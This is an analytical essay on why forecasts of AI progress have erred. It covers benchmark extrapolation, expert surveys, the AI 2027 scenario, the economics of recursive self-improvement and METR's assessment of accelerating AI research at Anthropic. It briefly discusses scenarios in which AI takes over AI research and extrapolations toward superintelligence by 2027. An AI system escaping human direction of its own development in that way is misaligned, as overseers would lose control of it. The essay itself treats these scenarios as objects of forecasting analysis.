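| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% |
| 5 | 12% | 40% |
| 8 | 18% | 84% |

Suppose a benchmark score starts at 2%, and one forecaster adds two percentage points per step while another doubles the odds of a correct answer. After one step, their forecasts are almost the same. After three, the odds have risen eightfold, from 2/98 to 16/98, which gives a score of about 14%, compared with 8% from adding points. After eight, the first forecaster expects AI to still fail most of the benchmark, while the second expects the benchmark to be nearly solved. Forecasters who add points will therefore underpredict most on new and difficult benchmarks, where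 scores start low.

The odds don't always grow steadily either. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3 scored at most 18.7% on FrontierMath. The odds doubled about 1.6 times between that score and the 40.7% reached at the end of 2025. They doubled about 4.5 times in the next nine months, as the record rose to 94%, although the corrected problems exaggerate that figure. A forecast for 2026 based on a perfect linear fit to the 2025 odds would again have been too low.

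### Achievements with no trend behind them

Some milestones have no earlier trend to extrapolate. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November by working with internal Claude models.

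LEAP's experts were closer but still far off. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Murphy and colleagues found that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

AI had solved no Millennium Prize problems until September 2026, so forecasters had no trend in solutions to extrapolate. An answer of "thirty years" fits Alexander's suspicion that researchers name a length of time that sounds right for a hard problem. A careful forecaster could instead have watched FrontierMath and asked what a nearly perfect score would imply, but that requires judging how much harder an open problem is than a difficult one with a known answer. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, partly because he expected open problems to be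 much harder and partly because he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 included ten tasks of this kind, from playing video games to planning a wedding. In each of five fields she named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. By August, Planned Obsolescence reports, milestones were arriving somewhat faster than she had predicted, by 30% to 50%. The fields differed a lot:

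- Mathematics was well ahead. Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.
- Games were a little ahead. Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours.
- Video was roughly on schedule, although AI had not yet clearly made a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph of instructions.
- So was logistics. Whether AI could organise a child's birthday party was unclear, and a wedding for 100 guests was clearly beyond it.

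Cotra notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A list of vaguer tasks might have shown a smaller error, or none.

Forecasters can also overpredict change when it depends on people's reactions as well as technology. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that most of the technical predictions held up in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. But the surge in AI propaganda was much smaller than the scenario predicted, and the internet did not divide into separate ideological networks. Extrapolating past growth would not have helped much in predicting either outcome.

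### When extrapolators overshoot

AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the result was 80.9%. They had good arguments for their forecast. Coding suits reasoning models, developers compete over that benchmark, and scores often rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The steep part has to end somewhere, though, and Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. Some respondents had also seen a starting score of 71.7% for o3, but o3 had needed five attempts at each problem to reach it, and the best single-attempt score was 62%.

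The best-known overshoot is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It predicted a score of 85% on the same benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events were moving at about 65% of the pace it predicted. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

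These percentages depend heavily on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue. Across individual predictions, the February mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they consider that method worse. METR's time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in the authors' own model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70% to 90%, but its authors had by then dropped older predictions from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had come in low. So the rise from 65% doesn't by itself show that AI has been catching up with the scenario.

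*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts. Even so, it underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it projected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

One group of extrapolators overshot by far more. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%, 25 points above the result. An analyst at Epoch AI who had considered 75% a reasonable forecast later admitted reading too much into o3. Forecasters are tempted to expect another jump after a sudden one, and to expect progress to end after a pause.

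### Is the error shrinking?

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most over the 18 months to October 2026, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what the leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

The gap between LEAP's experts and AI Digest's respondents suggests that following AI closely matters more than general expertise. Expecting fast progress seems to matter less, since AI Digest respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no more accurately than those who expected it later. But the two surveys asked about different dates, and people who volunteer for a forecasting survey about AI probably already follow its benchmarks, so their accuracy is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

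Some forecasters seem to be learning. Todd says that he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. In the summer of 2025 and again the next spring, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts', according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters now also expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts do. Yet a single new model nearly reached the level that they had forecast for the whole year in this same survey.

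Many of the misses are the same miss counted more than once, so they are weaker evidence that the error persists than the same number of independent misses would be. FrontierMath appears in the AI Digest survey, in LEAP, on Metaculus and in Todd's review, and Todd is a member of LEAP. The same few models also set the records on mathematics, coding and time horizons.

Scoring forecasts before their target date also biases the results toward underprediction. Most of these questions ask for the best score by a certain date, and a record can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong early, but one that is too high can't be until the date arrives. Of LEAP's forecasts for 2030, only the underpredictions can have been proven wrong so far. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may well turn out too high, but in October he could not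 yet count it as a miss.

AI Digest's forecasts for 2025 avoid this problem because Epoch AI scored all of them at the end of the year. They also had the smallest errors. AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave its closing date as 25 January. When those forecasts resolve on 31 December, they will show how well a similar group predicted a year when AI moved faster, counting both overpredictions and underpredictions.

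## Does AI that speeds up AI research make forecasts too low again?

Forecasters who know the current pace of AI progress can still underpredict if that pace keeps rising. AI could cause such a rise because it now does part of AI research. A developer uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest new methods. Those methods help produce a better model, which can do more of the work on the next one. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, some experts expect this feedback to compress several years of progress into one through software alone, while others expect it to be slowed by a shortage of computing power or by new ideas becoming harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues left this feedback out of their forecasts.

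### Why a straight line falls short

Suppose effective compute is growing by *g* orders of magnitude a year, and feedback adds *a* to that rate every year. After *T* years, total growth is *g* × *T* + ½ × *a* × *T*². A forecaster who knows *g* exactly and draws a straight line misses the second part:

signed error = ½ × *a* × *T*²

If *a* is 0.2, the forecast is too low by 0.1 orders of magnitude after one year, 0.9 after three and 2.5 (a factor of about 300) after five. This kind of error is barely noticeable in one-year forecasts.

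Updating the forecast every year doesn't remove the error. The average pace over the last two years equals the pace one year ago, so it is already 0.2 too low when the forecaster uses it. The forecast for the next year is then 0.3 too low, and so is each later year's forecast while the acceleration lasts. If the pace instead jumps once and then stays steady, forecasters catch up once they have enough data.

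### When the feedback grows and when it fades

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when such feedback can sustain itself. Suppose that algorithms become 1% more efficient while staff and computing power stay the same. To keep algorithms growing at the same percentage rate, researchers must now add 1% more improvement each year than before. Whether they do depends on this sum:

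total feedback = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on discovery)

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. The direct effect is how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, since one discovery may lead to others or leave only harder ones. This effect is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. The rest of the sum is new and comes from a loop in which better algorithms make better models, which help find more algorithms.

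If the total is above 1, growth speeds up even without extra staff or chips, and if it is below 1, growth slows. At a total of 0.7, every tenfold improvement in algorithms halves the rate at which they improve, and at 1.3 it doubles that rate. Automating all of AI research would therefore not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although the statistician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow from a machine more intelligent than people.

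Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total passes 1 if each extra point on the ECI makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The best models have been gaining about 15 points a year, so a 9% gain per point multiplies research productivity by roughly 3.6 each year, compared with about 8 at the 15% threshold. They describe the estimate as rough and see signs that the return is rising.

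A total below 1 doesn't rule out faster progress now. The threshold assumes that staff and computing power stay fixed, but both have been growing. A developer can therefore speed up for a year or more even if the feedback would fade without that growth.

Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and so for further improvements. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of that article. This loop is slower than one that runs through software because it depends on how fast the industry can build.

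### How much a shortage of experiment compute would matter

Researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this limit with a standard formula from economics. With equal weight on the two inputs, it is:

pace = (½ × *L*^*ρ* + ½ × *E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*L* is research labour and *E* is experiment compute, both relative to today's level. The number *ρ* describes how well one can replace the other. As *ρ* approaches zero, the pace becomes the square root of *L* × *E*, which has no ceiling. If *ρ* is negative, a ceiling appears. With experiment compute fixed, the formula gives:

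| Research labour | Pace if *ρ* is close to 0 | Pace if *ρ* is −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.8× |
| 100× | 10× | 6× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | about 30× |

At ten times today's labour the two cases are hard to tell apart, so forecasters could learn little from the early stages of an acceleration about where it will stop. Even with a ceiling of 30, a forecast that ignored the acceleration could be far too low, because decades of progress at today's pace could happen in a single year. The formula covers only the shortage of chips. Progress would also slow as new ideas became harder to find, and Cunningham and colleagues add that research could stall because models lack judgement about which experiments to run, or because data runs short.

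### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and METR took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models itself.

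Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

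Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, so part of its speed-up could be a recovery.

The 1.4 is the more relevant figure for forecasts of the best score by any developer, but even that is hard to see in public results. The ECI record has risen no faster since November 2025 than over the previous year and a half. Unreleased models partly explain the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the latest internal models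 raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that the Mythos jump might be temporary, because the model may belong to a new, larger class that used more compute than the trend implied. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR was much less sure what had caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but that other factors had probably mattered a lot when progress first accelerated in late 2025. METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring had probably contributed most. Another said people used to skip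 experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas.

AI was still mainly helping people do research. It had not yet made highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff reported early signs that it soon could. AI-driven research used only about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

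*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding matters most to forecasters, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

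Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. METR relied more on the redacted evidence than on the benchmark figures, so the redacted evidence may well be stronger. But the published figures alone would support anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

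1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Suppose that algorithms and training compute each used to add one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total means four units instead of two. Training compute still adds one, so algorithms have to add three, which is three times as many as before. If algorithms had already supplied two thirds of all progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, and uses a range of two to three.

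2. **From algorithms to labour.** Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling it takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine.

3. **Allowing for harder ideas.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to sustain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks that the labour of Anthropic's researchers may have to be worth about ten times what it would be without AI. She calls this figure very uncertain.

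A tenfold increase here means each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve much less than that, because they would duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The following table applies the first two steps, with algorithms and training compute counting equally:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed |
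|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative estimate) | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8× | 7.8× |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 4.6× | 21× |

Direct evidence on how much AI speeds up labour is too weak to choose between these rows. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold in October. Cotra notes that this is close to her tenfold figure, but staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR gave the result little weight.

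Code output is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold rise would more than double researchers' overall productivity if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Anthropic's published evidence is therefore consistent with a researcher's output having doubled or risen tenfold.

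### AI or computing power?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but R&D compute also includes experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test will buy or free up more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety:

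software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes labour *K* times as productive and the company also multiplies its R&D compute by *K*, software progress speeds up by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of that gain and compute 45%. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute, and the remaining 20% is still due to other factors.

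Cotra and Tadepalli use nearly the same formula for research, but they differ on whether experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. In Cotra's calculation, where it did, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes about nine times the labour. If compute grows along with labour, three times as much of each is enough.

Tadepalli's case rests on what a sensible company would do rather than on a record of what Anthropic did. Interviews give it some support, since one researcher told METR that ideas and compute, rather than code, now limited the work. Spending figures don't settle the point. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports fourfold yearly growth, but steady growth would not explain an acceleration, because R&D compute would have to have grown faster after October 2025 than before.

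Tadepalli's split also assumes that each additional chip costs the same. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the argument, reports that Tadepalli concedes this is probably false, because a company short of chips has to take them from training or from customers. If the cost of one more chip rose 2.5-fold with every doubling of R&D compute, a tenfold gain in labour would justify only about twice as much compute. Labour would then supply about 80% of the combined contribution of labour and compute, instead of 55%. Tadepalli thinks costs rise less steeply than that.

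Part of the dispute is about what counts as a cause. By Tadepalli's own account, Anthropic expanded its experiments because AI had given it more ideas to test, so neither part of the gain would have happened without AI. METR's 80% could be right if that is enough to count AI as a cause of both parts.

For forecasts of the next few years, the split between labour and compute matters more than the label. If labour accounted for most of the progress, progress can keep accelerating while chip supply grows at its usual pace. If compute accounted for nearly half, Anthropic needs ever more chips for experiments. It can shift some from other uses, but that is a one-time gain, as it was in the early expansion of RL. After that, a slowdown in chip supply would slow the feedback too.

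### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to additional compute and investment in its organisation.

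Weeks later, in an interview covered by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if that help began to matter only with the latest models. The October account is better evidence for the period it covers because it rests on a measured index, while the later remark is one executive's judgement.

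DeepMind's October result also shows why the volume of AI-written code is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. A company can hand over most of its coding to AI and still progress at the old pace if people have to check the work or if experiments take most of the time. Even so, forecasts of the best available model will be too low if just one company at or near the frontier speeds up.

### Had forecasters allowed for it?

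Some forecasts, including Davidson's 2023 model and *AI 2027*, had allowed for a great deal of acceleration. Mowshowitz judges that a twofold speed-up in October 2026 is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, although events overall have moved more slowly than in that scenario.

More cautious forecasts were too low, though by how much depends on which of METR's figures one uses. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That is far below the 1.9 measured at Anthropic but only slightly below the 1.4 for all developers. By Cotra's arithmetic, Greenblatt's range corresponds to labour worth about 1.7 to 2.6 times as much. That fits *My picture of the present in AI*, which put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later.

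The same expectation shaped the reaction to larger claims. When Anthropic cited a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. The claim, if true, would mean radically shorter timelines, according to the post's full title. METR's main estimate now points to a labour gain of at least fourfold, unless much of the progress came from extra compute.

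People who use AI at work also expected its help to grow more slowly than it had. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI tools had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times as much for March 2027. Growth at the previous year's rate would make it about 3.1 times. These self-reports are unreliable, but the respondents expected a slowdown relative to their own estimates, as the superforecasters of 2022 did with training costs.

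Anthropic itself was unsure of the size of the effect. In August it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same report Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

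Some forecasters now extrapolate the acceleration itself. Cotra points out that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extends Anthropic's data on automation and gets Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These extrapolations assume that AI will keep speeding up AI research strongly even as new ideas get harder to find. If that effect weakened even moderately, the predicted dates would be much too early.

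### When the feedback makes forecasts too low

The direction of the error depends on which pattern forecasters assume and which one occurs. Take an ECI record that has been rising by 15 points a year. Feedback could leave that pace unchanged, raise it once by the 1.4 times that METR found across developers, or raise it by that factor every year. The table gives the signed error after two years, in points:

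| What happens | Forecast extends the old pace | Forecast assumes one step up | Forecast assumes compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace stays at 15 a year | 0 | −12 | −20 |
| Pace steps up to 21 and stays there | +12 | 0 | −8 |
| Pace rises by 40% every year | +20 | +8 | 0 |

Most published forecasts made before November 2026 belong in or near the left-hand column, so any lasting speed-up would have made them too low. Forecasters who have read METR's assessment are more likely to be in the middle column, where their forecasts will be too low only if the acceleration continues.

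Acceleration will continue only if feedback exceeds Cunningham and colleagues' threshold or inputs grow fast enough to make up the shortfall. Their September estimate was below the threshold but rising, and developers will probably find it harder to add chips for experiments after 2028 if spending slows as planned. Everything measured so far is consistent with forecasts being too low again for two or three years, followed by a period in which the boldest are too high. Forecasters who rely on public scores will notice either change late, because developers use their best models internally before releasing them.
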